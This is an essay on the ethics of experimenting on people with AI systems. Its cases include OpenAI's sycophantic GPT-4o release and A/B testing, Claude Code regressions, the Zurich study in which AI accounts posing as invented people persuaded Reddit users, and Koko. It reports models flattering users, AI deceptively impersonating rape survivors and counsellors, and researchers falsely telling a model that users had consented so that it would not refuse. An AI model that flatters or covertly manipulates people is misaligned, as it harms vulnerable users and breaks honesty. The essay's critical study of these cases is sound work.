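OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like those that score well. For the April update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes had each looked good separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

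OpenAI then puts each new version through a series of checks. Automated evaluations measure how well it does at mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety evaluations, which can block a release, mostly test for harm that a malicious user could do, but also cover answers about suicide and health. Experienced staff talk to the model at length in what they call a "vibe check". If the version still looks like an improvement, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how they use the product.

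None of these checks measured sycophancy. The evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some staff testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and launched the new version. It has since called this the wrong decision.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

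The two accounts differ over what staff knew. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal test result. But if the employees are right, staff had already identified a problem that the A/B test could not measure, which makes the launch harder to excuse.

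It is also unclear whether the vibe check came before the A/B test, as OpenAI lists it, or afterwards, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it. If it came before, OpenAI tried HH on users despite its own experts' unease; otherwise, their doubts counted only against the launch. OpenAI now says it should give hands-on testing more weight before making a model available to *any* users, which would include those in an A/B test.

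### The test, the release and the harm

OpenAI began releasing HH to everyone on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had HH for three or four days. The people in the A/B test had it earlier, but OpenAI did not say in its post how many there were or how long the test lasted.

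Withdrawing HH did not end the flattery. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some families have sued. The reporters do not link any of these cases to the A/B test, and the dates suggest HH cannot explain all of the trouble. In March, Altman and other leaders were already receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Damaging conversations continued through the summer, months after HH was gone. If OpenAI's updates contributed to these crises, the ordinary releases are more likely causes than the test, because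 they reached far more people for far longer.

Asking for consent would therefore have let the small group in the A/B test refuse, but it would have done little for most of the people who later came to harm. Everyone outside the test depended on OpenAI to interpret the result correctly. Meyer defends A/B tests on the grounds that the company learns which version is better, but OpenAI had learned only which version people preferred.

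Even a test that measured harm could easily have missed it. After releasing a new model in August, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, a test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to change the average rating much, so the company would notice them only if it looked for them.

OpenAI has promised to treat personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. In some cases, it also plans to add an "alpha" phase, in which users who opt in try a version before release and give direct feedback. This should help with faults that people can describe. Users complained about HH's flattery as soon as it came out, and volunteers could have made the same complaint earlier. But volunteers are probably keener on new technology than other users, and someone close to becoming delusional may not volunteer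 or may love the new version. OpenAI also plans to use the alpha phase alongside A/B tests, so it can still test versions on people who did not opt in.

### What OpenAI asked of paid volunteers

In the same month as the HH release, by contrast, OpenAI researchers argued that a company should tell its users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and include only those who choose to take part (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). Working with the MIT Media Lab, they analysed ordinary users' conversations and separately ran a trial on recruited participants. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the trial's full results.

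In the first part of the study, software classified over 3 million ChatGPT conversations by their emotional content, without anyone at OpenAI reading them. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for three months and received 4,076 answers to a pop-up survey.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial and gave each a special ChatGPT account to use for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a formal voice or an "engaging" voice, which was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". They also assigned each person personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

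| | Analysis of ordinary use | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | ChatGPT users, with a focus on heavy users of voice mode | 981 people who finished the study |
| What the researchers changed | Nothing | The chatbot's manner and, for most people, the topic |
| What people agreed to | OpenAI's data policy, and the survey if they chose to answer it | Informed consent, including close analysis of their own data |
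| Outside review | None reported for this part | A review board approved the trial |
| Payment | None reported | $100 for finishing |
| What it could show | How people use ChatGPT when left alone | Whether the chatbot's manner affects them |

Phang and colleagues found that a small share of users accounted for much of the emotional conversation. They could not tell whether ChatGPT was drawing these people in or something in their lives had changed, because OpenAI knew little about them. The trial could separate the effects of different versions. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people given either voice version were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those given the text version, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

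In the trial, people who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Heavy use may not have caused this, because the researchers chose which version each person used but not how long they used it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and saw less of other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

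Consent also let the researchers examine individual conversations closely and ask about people's lives, which they could not do with ordinary users. But it made the study smaller and less natural. About 61% of the recruits did not complete it, and if some left because the chatbot upset them, the results would leave out the people of most interest. The $100 payment for completion may have kept others in the study after they would have preferred to stop. The Belmont Report warns about this kind of pressure, although $100 for a month of short daily sessions and questionnaires does not look excessive.

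The trial and the HH test were more alike than their treatment of consent suggests. Both gave people chatbots with different personalities and observed what they did. OpenAI's survey from November 2024 had found that users, especially heavy users, were sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's personality. OpenAI could argue that the trial was an experiment on emotional well-being while the HH test was meant to improve a product. But if consent is required only when a company sets out to measure well-being, the company can avoid asking for it by measuring something else. A better rule would be based on how much the change could affect people. Under that rule, a marked change in personality needs more care than a faster search function, whatever the company measures.

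### Do A/B tests favour chatbots that keep people coming back?

HH was one bad choice, but A/B testing might push chatbots in the same direction over time without anyone intending it. If a company tries many small changes and keeps only those that do well on measures that include how often people return, the surviving changes will tend to be those that bring people back, whether or not they are good for users.

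An A/B test that counts returning users does not show why they returned. A change can bring people back by making the chatbot more useful, but also by making it agree with their mistakes, end each answer with an unnecessary question, hide gaps in its knowledge so that they don't try a rival, or encourage them to treat it as a friend. Making a chatbot more useful is difficult, and some of these other changes may be easier.

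An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits because people come back to a product they find useful. This is often true, but people also return to things that are not useful. HH did well on this measure while being worse in a way that OpenAI itself later recognised.

The GPT-4o episode is still only partial evidence for the argument, because the flattery seems to have come mainly from training on users' ratings. The A/B test then failed to stop it. Training can adjust a model in great detail, while an A/B test normally leads to one decision, whether to release the new version or keep the old one, and so has much less power to shape the model. It would take many such decisions to build up a strong tendency.

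OpenAI has also acted against the tendency to flatter users. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold. By October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

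The OpenAI–MIT trial shows that a version people use more is not always worse for them. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, against 5.56 for the formal voice and 4.35 for text, so a company choosing by minutes would have picked the engaging voice. That voice did not do worse on the measures of well-being. Heavy users of the formal voice, however, socialised less and showed more compulsive use than heavy users of text. The participants were paid and had a daily quota, so ordinary users might behave differently.

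The best evidence would come from companies' own records. Researchers could take the winning and losing versions from many past A/B tests and ask them all the same questions, without knowing which had won. They would score each version on flattery, needless follow-up questions, false confidence and encouragement of emotional attachment, and separately on accuracy and helpfulness. The argument would be right if the winners repeatedly scored worse on the first four traits without scoring better on accuracy or helpfulness, and wrong if they were simply more helpful. Finding that chatbots have become more flattering over the years would not be enough, since training alone could have caused that. Outsiders can examine only released versions, so they rarely see the losing ones.

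### Tests on people who pay for Claude Code

Users of a work tool have a different complaint. They need it to behave the same way from day to day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can draw up a plan for the user to approve before it changes any code. In *Please do not A/B test my workflow* (March 2026), a developer who posts as ramoz complained that Anthropic was testing changes to this planning feature on paying users. The developer later removed details from the post, so it is weak evidence of exactly what Anthropic changed.

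Readers on the forum Hacker News disagreed about how serious this was. One thought A/B tests were not inherently wrong, but that they should not make the tool much less effective for some users. Another thought language models were a special case, because it is already difficult to get the same result from them twice. This second point seems right for professional users. A programmer who gets a worse plan than yesterday may spend hours looking for a mistake in their own instructions. They have also paid for the tool, so the usual defence of A/B tests on free websites, that users are getting something for nothing, does not apply.

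People who use the programmer's software are exposed too. If a test version of a coding assistant writes faulty code that goes into a clinic's booking system, the experiment affects patients who may never have heard of the product.

A month later Anthropic published an account of a different problem. Users had been complaining for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the decline to three changes, which were product changes rather than A/B tests:

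- On 4 March it reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude did by default, to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told Claude to keep its messages short, which made its code worse. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

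The first change came closest to respecting users' choices, because Anthropic explained it in a message inside the product and let users switch back to the higher setting. Most kept the default, even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. They may have been content, but many probably never considered switching, which is a reason to be careful about treating an opt-out as consent.

Each change affected different users at different times, so the decline looked inconsistent, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce. When a company runs several experiments at once, its own staff may struggle to tell which version of the product a user has, and it is even harder for the user to tell.

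Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users had already cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency.

On 23 April Anthropic reset the usage limits of all its subscribers, giving each a fresh allowance for how much they could use the product in a given period. This remedy in kind was sensible in some respects. Subscribers did not have to prove that they had received bad answers or that a particular change had caused them. The reset also addressed one of the complaints, because Anthropic believes the bug had been using up people's allowances too quickly.

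But the reset bore little relation to what each person had lost. A subscriber who had just reached the limit gained a full allowance, while one who had barely used theirs gained almost nothing. Those who had cancelled in frustration got no benefit. And more time with Claude Code does not make up for a week spent repairing its mistakes. This kind of remedy works well enough as a quick apology to millions of people for a nuisance, but it could not compensate someone for a serious loss.

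Anthropic also promised to run more evaluations and to gradually roll out changes that might make Claude less capable. Those rollouts are themselves field trials on the users who get a change first, so Anthropic needs to monitor those users closely and be able to reverse the change quickly.

In the same week, according to Nolan, Anthropic was running a more familiar kind of commercial test. For some people, its pricing page listed Claude Code as unavailable on the $20-a-month plan. The company's head of growth later said this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups. Like Amazon's DVD prices, it treated people differently for reasons unrelated to them. Someone who believed the page might have bought a more expensive plan or gone to a competitor, while most people were still offered Claude Code on the $20 plan. Fair compensation for anyone who paid more because of the test would be easy to calculate.

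### What users can find out and refuse

The settings users argue about most concern training, not experiments. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (The AI Downside, 2026), from a website critical of AI, describes a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". It is on by default for consumers, and switching it off stops OpenAI from using their future conversations to train its models. Training is off by default for business customers. Some users reported that the setting had switched back on after an app update or a change of plan, while OpenAI says it respects people's choices.

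Training uses what a person has written to build a later model, while an experiment changes the answers that person gets now. Someone might be happy to contribute their chats but object to receiving a test version, or the reverse. OpenAI presents its setting as a control over training, so users can't assume it also opts them out of A/B tests.

In these cases, the companies disclosed their experiments only in general terms or late. In its post on sycophancy, OpenAI explains that it runs A/B tests on a small number of users and describes what it measures, but it does not mention telling those users or letting them decline. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations, but that promise concerns releases rather than experiments. Anthropic explained its pricing test only after the changed page had appeared. In its account of the Claude Code problems,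 it promised gradual rollouts but did not say whether it would tell users they were in one.

Programmers may be able to avoid some of these changes by using a model through a company's API, an interface for other software, where a given version tends to stay the same for longer. None of Anthropic's three changes affected its API. But people have to write or buy their own software to use this option, so it doesn't help someone who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce.

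Users have continued to complain about unexplained changes. In September 2026, The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* collected a week of Hacker News comments in which users said that models had quietly become worse over the previous few months, and that they couldn't prove it because companies change what they serve without notice. Such a user might be in an A/B test, have received an ordinary update, have run into a bug, or be imagining the decline. Anthropic's experience in the spring shows that these complaints are sometimes correct and that even the company may need weeks to find the cause.

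Companies could fix much of this without asking anyone for consent. They could attach a version number to each conversation and, when a test ends, publish its dates, what they changed and roughly how many people were in it. Publishing afterwards would not alert users during the test, so it would not bias the results. A person who had lost work or taken bad advice could then check which version had answered them and use that information to support a refund request.

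## Can an AI experiment that deceives people be justified?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on the online forum r/changemyview under the names of invented people, to find out how well language models could change minds. People who used ChatGPT or Claude Code during an A/B test at least knew they were dealing with an AI, but many of the forum's members did not.

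r/changemyview is a forum on Reddit, a site made up of communities with their own rules and volunteer moderators. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, even partly, they award its writer a "delta".

### The Zurich experiment

The researchers' draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes randomly assigning new posts to three conditions. In one, a language model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. For every post, the software drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. One of the researchers' accounts then published the winner, usually within half an hour. A team member read each comment first to check that it was not harmful.

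| Condition | What the AI worked from | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 0.17 | 0.12–0.23 |
| Personalised | The post and the poster's inferred traits | 0.18 | 0.13–0.25 |
| Community-aligned | Training on past comments that had earned deltas | 0.09 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Human baseline | | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |

These rates call for some caution because they seem to depend a good deal on which comments the researchers counted. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. The personalised replies did about as well as the generic ones, so the profiling made no detectable difference.

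The accounts often claimed personal histories. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the post in which the moderators told members about the experiment, listed accounts that claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another account claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released, and found that 43% claimed some personal identity.

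The invented identities also make the results harder to interpret. If someone gave a delta to a supposed surrogate mother, nobody can tell whether they were persuaded by the argument or by the false belief that its writer had experienced surrogacy.

The researchers also falsely told the profiling model in its instructions that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They presumably did this to stop the model from refusing the task.

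### An unreviewed change of method

The researchers had applied to their faculty's ethics committee in April 2024. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the application covered four studies of whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse", one of which would use AI agents in online forums. The moderators say that the committee authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without first consulting the committee.

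The researchers had told the moderators about a provision for group applications, which a team can submit before it has settled the details of each study. They may therefore have thought the rules allowed the change. The provision remains in the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee's guide for applicants, which lets a group application run for up to four years. Researchers need to apply again only if a change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they must check this themselves.

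The committee had doubts about the forum study, which it called "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full, but this advice was not binding. The forum banned undisclosed AI content, and the researchers later acknowledged that they had broken this rule. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so.

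### The aftermath

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling members on 26 April. The university had given the principal investigator a formal warning, but it also described the risks as minimal and said that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the importance of the findings.

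Two days after the announcement, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said that Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. It is unclear what came of the legal demands.

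Not publishing the study had a drawback. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that nobody will probably ever fully assess whether the findings were accurate. Yet the draft still circulates, so people can quote its striking numbers without a journal's scrutiny. The moderators opposed publication because they thought it would reward the researchers and encourage others to copy them. This is a serious argument, but a university can also deter researchers by disciplining them.

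The university promised to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand. Its committee's September 2025 guide does not mention online communities.

### How the study measures up

A review board can waive consent for a low-risk study, but deceiving participants needs more justification because it also gives them false beliefs. The Belmont Report accepts incomplete disclosure only if it is truly necessary, hides no risks that are more than minimal, and comes with a plan for debriefing people where appropriate. Psychologists' codes of ethics commonly add that people should be able to withdraw their data once they learn of the deception.

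The claim of low risk is plausible for many of the comments, such as one that defended Costco's chicken. But another account described being sexually abused at 15, and a real survivor who replied with their own story would have been confiding in a machine. One account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The researchers said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. That is hard to reconcile with this example, and it suggests that reading every comment was a weak safeguard.

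The researchers also did not know who they were exposing. Reddit accepts users from the age of 13, but the youngest age group in the profiling instructions was 18 to 24, so a 15-year-old could only have been classified as an adult or "unknown".

The experiment also harmed the forum as a whole. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether members will still trust that they are talking to people and, if they don't, whether the forum can serve its purpose. Other people's bots may already have been there, and members' trust may have been misplaced, but that would have been a reason to warn members rather than add 34 more false accounts.

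Debriefing was late and incomplete. The Zurich committee's guide says that researchers who use deception must tell participants about it, and explain its purpose, immediately after collecting the data. Someone deceived in November had to wait five months. About 40 days of that delay came after the researchers had contacted the moderators, and so was not entirely their fault. A public notice does not reach members who have left, but the researchers knew the username of every person whose post they had answered. They could have written to each one to say which account they had used and whether they had profiled that person.

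There is no sign that the researchers planned to let people withdraw their data. The guide goes further than allowing withdrawal and requires written consent before researchers use data they collected covertly. The researchers eventually abandoned the whole dataset, which had the same effect as if everyone had withdrawn, but they did so under public pressure and without asking anyone.

### Did the researchers need to deceive people?

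The researchers' best defence is that consent would have changed the behaviour they wanted to measure. Someone who knows a reply comes from an AI will read it differently, and paid volunteers in a laboratory know they are being watched. Propagandists who use AI to influence a forum will not ask its members for permission, so a study of people who have been warned might underestimate the danger. A laboratory study might also overestimate the danger, because volunteers have to read arguments that forum members could skip.

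In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide good evidence that the setting matters. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, which it did for eight weeks. A separate group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

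The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 0.034. On a hypothetical ballot, these effects would be shifts of 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. A researcher who had tested only the open conversation would have greatly overestimated what a chatbot can do in ordinary use, so the Zurich team was right to want a realistic test.

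But Velez and colleagues obtained consent for their experiment. They told people at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, without saying what it would be about. This did not make the experiment unworkable, because participants in the covert group were only slightly more likely than the others to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

It did have drawbacks. The researchers invited 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand, and those who took part were more politically engaged than voters in general. Knowing that they might see persuasive material could also have made participants more wary. The study's account of consent doesn't mention debriefing, which is an ethical gap because people whose chatbot argued against their views for eight weeks should be told so.

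These participants also knew that they were using a chatbot, while the Zurich experiment tested what happens when an AI passes as a person. Researchers have also studied this with consent. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants agreed to take part and learned afterwards whether their persuader had been a human or an AI. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants likewise learned only at the end that they had been talking to a language model.

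*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with secret motives, treats its method as "authorized deception". Participants consented to the study, and the researchers excluded extreme and illegal topics and revealed the chatbot's hidden incentive in a full debriefing. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants in advance that information might be inaccurate and corrected the false claims before participants left.

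The Zurich team could have combined these methods by inviting Reddit users to a separate debating forum for two months, telling them that some accounts might be run by AI, and revealing at the end which ones were. Participants would have been more suspicious than usual, so the results would not have matched r/changemyview exactly. But r/changemyview is itself a poor model of how people encounter propaganda, because its members ask strangers to change their minds and reward those who succeed.

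Researchers can also have a model answer archived posts and ask volunteers to compare its replies with those people wrote at the time. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on members. This method is cheap and exposes nobody on the forum to the AI, but the volunteers may not hold the opinion being challenged, so their ratings show which arguments seem persuasive rather than which ones change people's minds.

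Controlled experiments can also measure behavior as well as opinions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

With these alternatives available, the Zurich experiment does not meet the condition of necessity. Deceiving people on the forum gave the researchers some extra realism, but they needed a stronger reason to deceive people who had never agreed to be misled. Propagandists' failure to ask for consent is not such a reason. A company that tests a bank's security imitates burglars, who don't ask permission, but it still gets the bank's permission first, even if the guards don't know when the test will happen.

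The team also concluded too quickly that bots could "seamlessly blend into online communities". Members never voiced suspicion, but Reddit had already removed 21 of the 34 accounts by the time the moderators announced the experiment. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of them before the researchers came forward.

### Can moderators consent for members?

If the bank is the model, the moderators are the obvious people to ask for permission, and they say they would have refused this study. One of them told Retraction Watch that the moderators are happy to help researchers, especially those who approach them beforehand, but do not accept active manipulation of members. Expecting a refusal is not a good reason to avoid asking.

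Even if the moderators had agreed, their permission would not have amounted to consent from the forum's users. According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the forum had 3.8 million of them. They had not chosen the moderators to represent them in matters of research, and some would have objected to a stranger's software guessing their ethnicity, whatever the moderators thought. A moderator's permission only gives researchers access to the forum, just as a head teacher's permission gives them access to a school.

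Moderators should be able to keep an experiment out of their forum, but their approval should not be enough to allow a deceptive one. Members rely on the rules that moderators set, and r/changemyview's ban on undisclosed AI gave its members good reason to expect that they were arguing with people. Researchers who override a moderator's refusal take away a protection that members had when they joined.

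A Retraction Watch reader, drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok, suggested that researchers could also ask a forum's members in general terms whether they would accept deceptive posts for research that might help the forum. Members who object could opt out, and the researchers would leave their posts alone. Jaidka and Ahmed think future guidelines may need to include community consultation and a ban on impersonating people in forums for debate. The ban seems right for posts by invented rape survivors even if most members would vote to allow them, because those most likely to be hurt would be a minority.

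### Koko and machine-written sympathy

Koko, an online service where people in distress exchange anonymous messages of support, tested AI on a more vulnerable group. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to help provide mental health support to about 4,000 people. The model drafted replies, which volunteers could send, edit or ignore. The test covered about 30,000 messages.

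Morris reported that people rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those volunteers wrote alone, and that response times halved. Koko nevertheless withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt empty.

Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people. Morris replied that he had worded the announcement badly, and that the feature was opt-in and everyone knew about it while it was live. Replies reportedly carried a note that they were written in collaboration with "Koko Bot". He also argued that the test added no risk, collected no identifying information and would have been exempt from the usual consent requirements at a university.

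If the note appeared on every message, Koko treated people much better than the Zurich researchers did. It didn't invent survivors, a human decided whether to send each reply, and recipients could discount a message as they read it instead of learning months later that an AI had written it. But only the volunteers opted in to using GPT-3. The people asking for help were just shown a label, and someone in crisis might not have understood that "Koko Bot" had written the message rather than just delivered it.

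Morris's own finding also weakens his defence. If people valued the messages less once they knew how Koko had produced them, they would have wanted to know beforehand. Before passing on each person's request, Koko could have asked whether they would accept a reply written with an AI's help. Those who said no could have waited a little longer for a reply written without AI.

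## What protects people who cannot opt out?

Koko could have asked its users first, but a company testing a driverless car cannot ask everyone who will cross the road in front of it. Mollen's ideas of coupling, the identification problem and the burden of withdrawing help explain why the usual protections fail in such places.

### Streets, homes and workplaces as test sites

A trial *couples* two options when people can no longer choose one without the other. One of Mollen's examples is a nightlife street where researchers spent two years testing coloured lighting designed to reduce aggression. During the trial, people could no longer spend an evening there without taking part in the experiment, so the only way to refuse was to stay away.

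Mollen distinguishes this coupling from ordinary package deals such as toll roads, which drivers cannot use without paying. Drivers know about the toll and, if the road has always had one, have lost nothing they used to have. He accepts that putting a toll on a free road would be more like a field trial. Coupling is therefore most troubling when a trial takes away an option people already had, especially if nobody tells them. How much people would have to give up to avoid the trial also matters. A shopper who dislikes a supermarket's test of anti-shoplifting software can usually shop elsewhere, but someone who lives, works or votes on a test street can't easily avoid it.

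Organisers can sometimes let people use a service without taking part in its trial. A website can show the old version to anyone who declines the new one, and an airport testing a biometric gate can keep a staffed desk beside it. But organisers cannot exempt individual visitors from experimental lighting in a public square, because everyone there is under the same lights.

The *identification problem* is that researchers often cannot tell whom a trial has exposed. The reason may be practical, since nobody keeps a list of the pedestrians who walked past a test car. It may also be unclear who should count. The car plainly affected a cyclist who swerved to avoid it, but it is less clear whether a driver stuck in the queue behind it should count. Earlier writers had seen that this problem makes consent difficult, and Mollen adds that it undermines most other protections too. Without knowing who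 was exposed, researchers cannot add up the risks, debrief people or compensate them.

Mollen gives an extreme example from the Algerian Sahara, where France tested nuclear weapons in the 1960s. By the time France accepted responsibility and offered compensation in 2010, many of the people affected had died or were hard to identify. Nomadic communities had also made jewellery and kitchen utensils from contaminated scrap metal they took from the sites, which carried the danger far beyond the test area. AI trials are rarely so dangerous, but their organisers will also have difficulty identifying the people affected if they keep no record of who was nearby.

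Withdrawing from a trial can be hard even when researchers know exactly who is taking part. At Delft University of Technology, people live in experimental houses where researchers test heating, insulation and smart-home systems. The residents signed up, but anyone who changes their mind has to move house. Even if a research landlord respects the right to leave without penalty by releasing the tenant from the lease, the tenant still loses their home.

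### Driverless cars in California

Companies drove autonomous vehicles more than 9 million test miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver, according to the California State Assembly. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for these tests. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk.

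California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company planning a driverless test to send local authorities a written notice listing every public road it will use, the start date, the days and times, and the number and types of vehicles. The company must also tell passengers what personal information it may collect about them. The written notice does not go to pedestrians, cyclists or other drivers, so residents learn of the test only if the city passes the information on or they see a test car. In Tempe, Arizona, neither Uber nor the state had told residents about the company's tests before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian there in 2018.

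California protects people mainly by regulating the cars. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles out of an emergency area within two minutes of being told to. They must report collisions and system failures, and keep for three years the sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This partly solves the identification problem, because someone hit by a test car can be matched to a record of what the car did, though someone who jumped out of its way probably can't be.

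In November 2026 the DMV used its power to act immediately. On 5 November three cars from Waymo, a commercial driverless taxi service, entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in California (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the 11 November order covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit.

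The DMV normally gives a company 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a testing permit. It can restrict the permit immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured before an investigation can finish. This finding doesn't require that anyone has already been hurt, and the DMV restricted Waymo after the construction-zone incidents even though the company says they involved no injuries or collisions.

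Construction crews were most at risk. They worked on a freeway and could not avoid Waymo's cars except by leaving the job. Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If so, most bystanders may be safer near a Waymo than near an ordinary car. But if the software handles ordinary traffic well and road closures badly, a road worker could be in more danger than before even while the average risk falls.

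Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was also the second time in 2026 that Waymo had stopped driverless freeway rides. The company paused them in May, reported more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones to the federal government in June, and later resumed the rides. Protection therefore requires both the power to stop a dangerous service and a check that the fault is gone before the service restarts. Without that check, the same work crews face the same danger again.

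The November restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrective action works. A company whose permit the DMV restricts can demand a hearing, but the rule gives no such right to the people who work on the road. The DMV has no authority outside the state, so crews in Phoenix, Miami and Austin depended on Waymo's own decision to pause freeway rides there.

Waymo can still learn in the meantime because it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. This is less dangerous for road workers than driverless operation, and somewhat more expensive and less convenient for Waymo, which seems the right way to divide the burden.

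### Facial recognition in London

Passers-by could see the equipment in London's police trials of live facial recognition, but avoiding it was harder than the police had suggested. In these trials, which the Metropolitan Police ran between 2016 and 2019, cameras scanned crowds and software compared each face with a watchlist of wanted people. Officers put up posters and handed out leaflets. Before one of the later trials, the police said they would not regard people as suspicious merely for declining to be scanned.

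At a trial in Romford in January 2019, a man pulled his top up over his lower face as he approached the cameras. Officers stopped him because he had covered his face, photographed him anyway and, after an angry exchange, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

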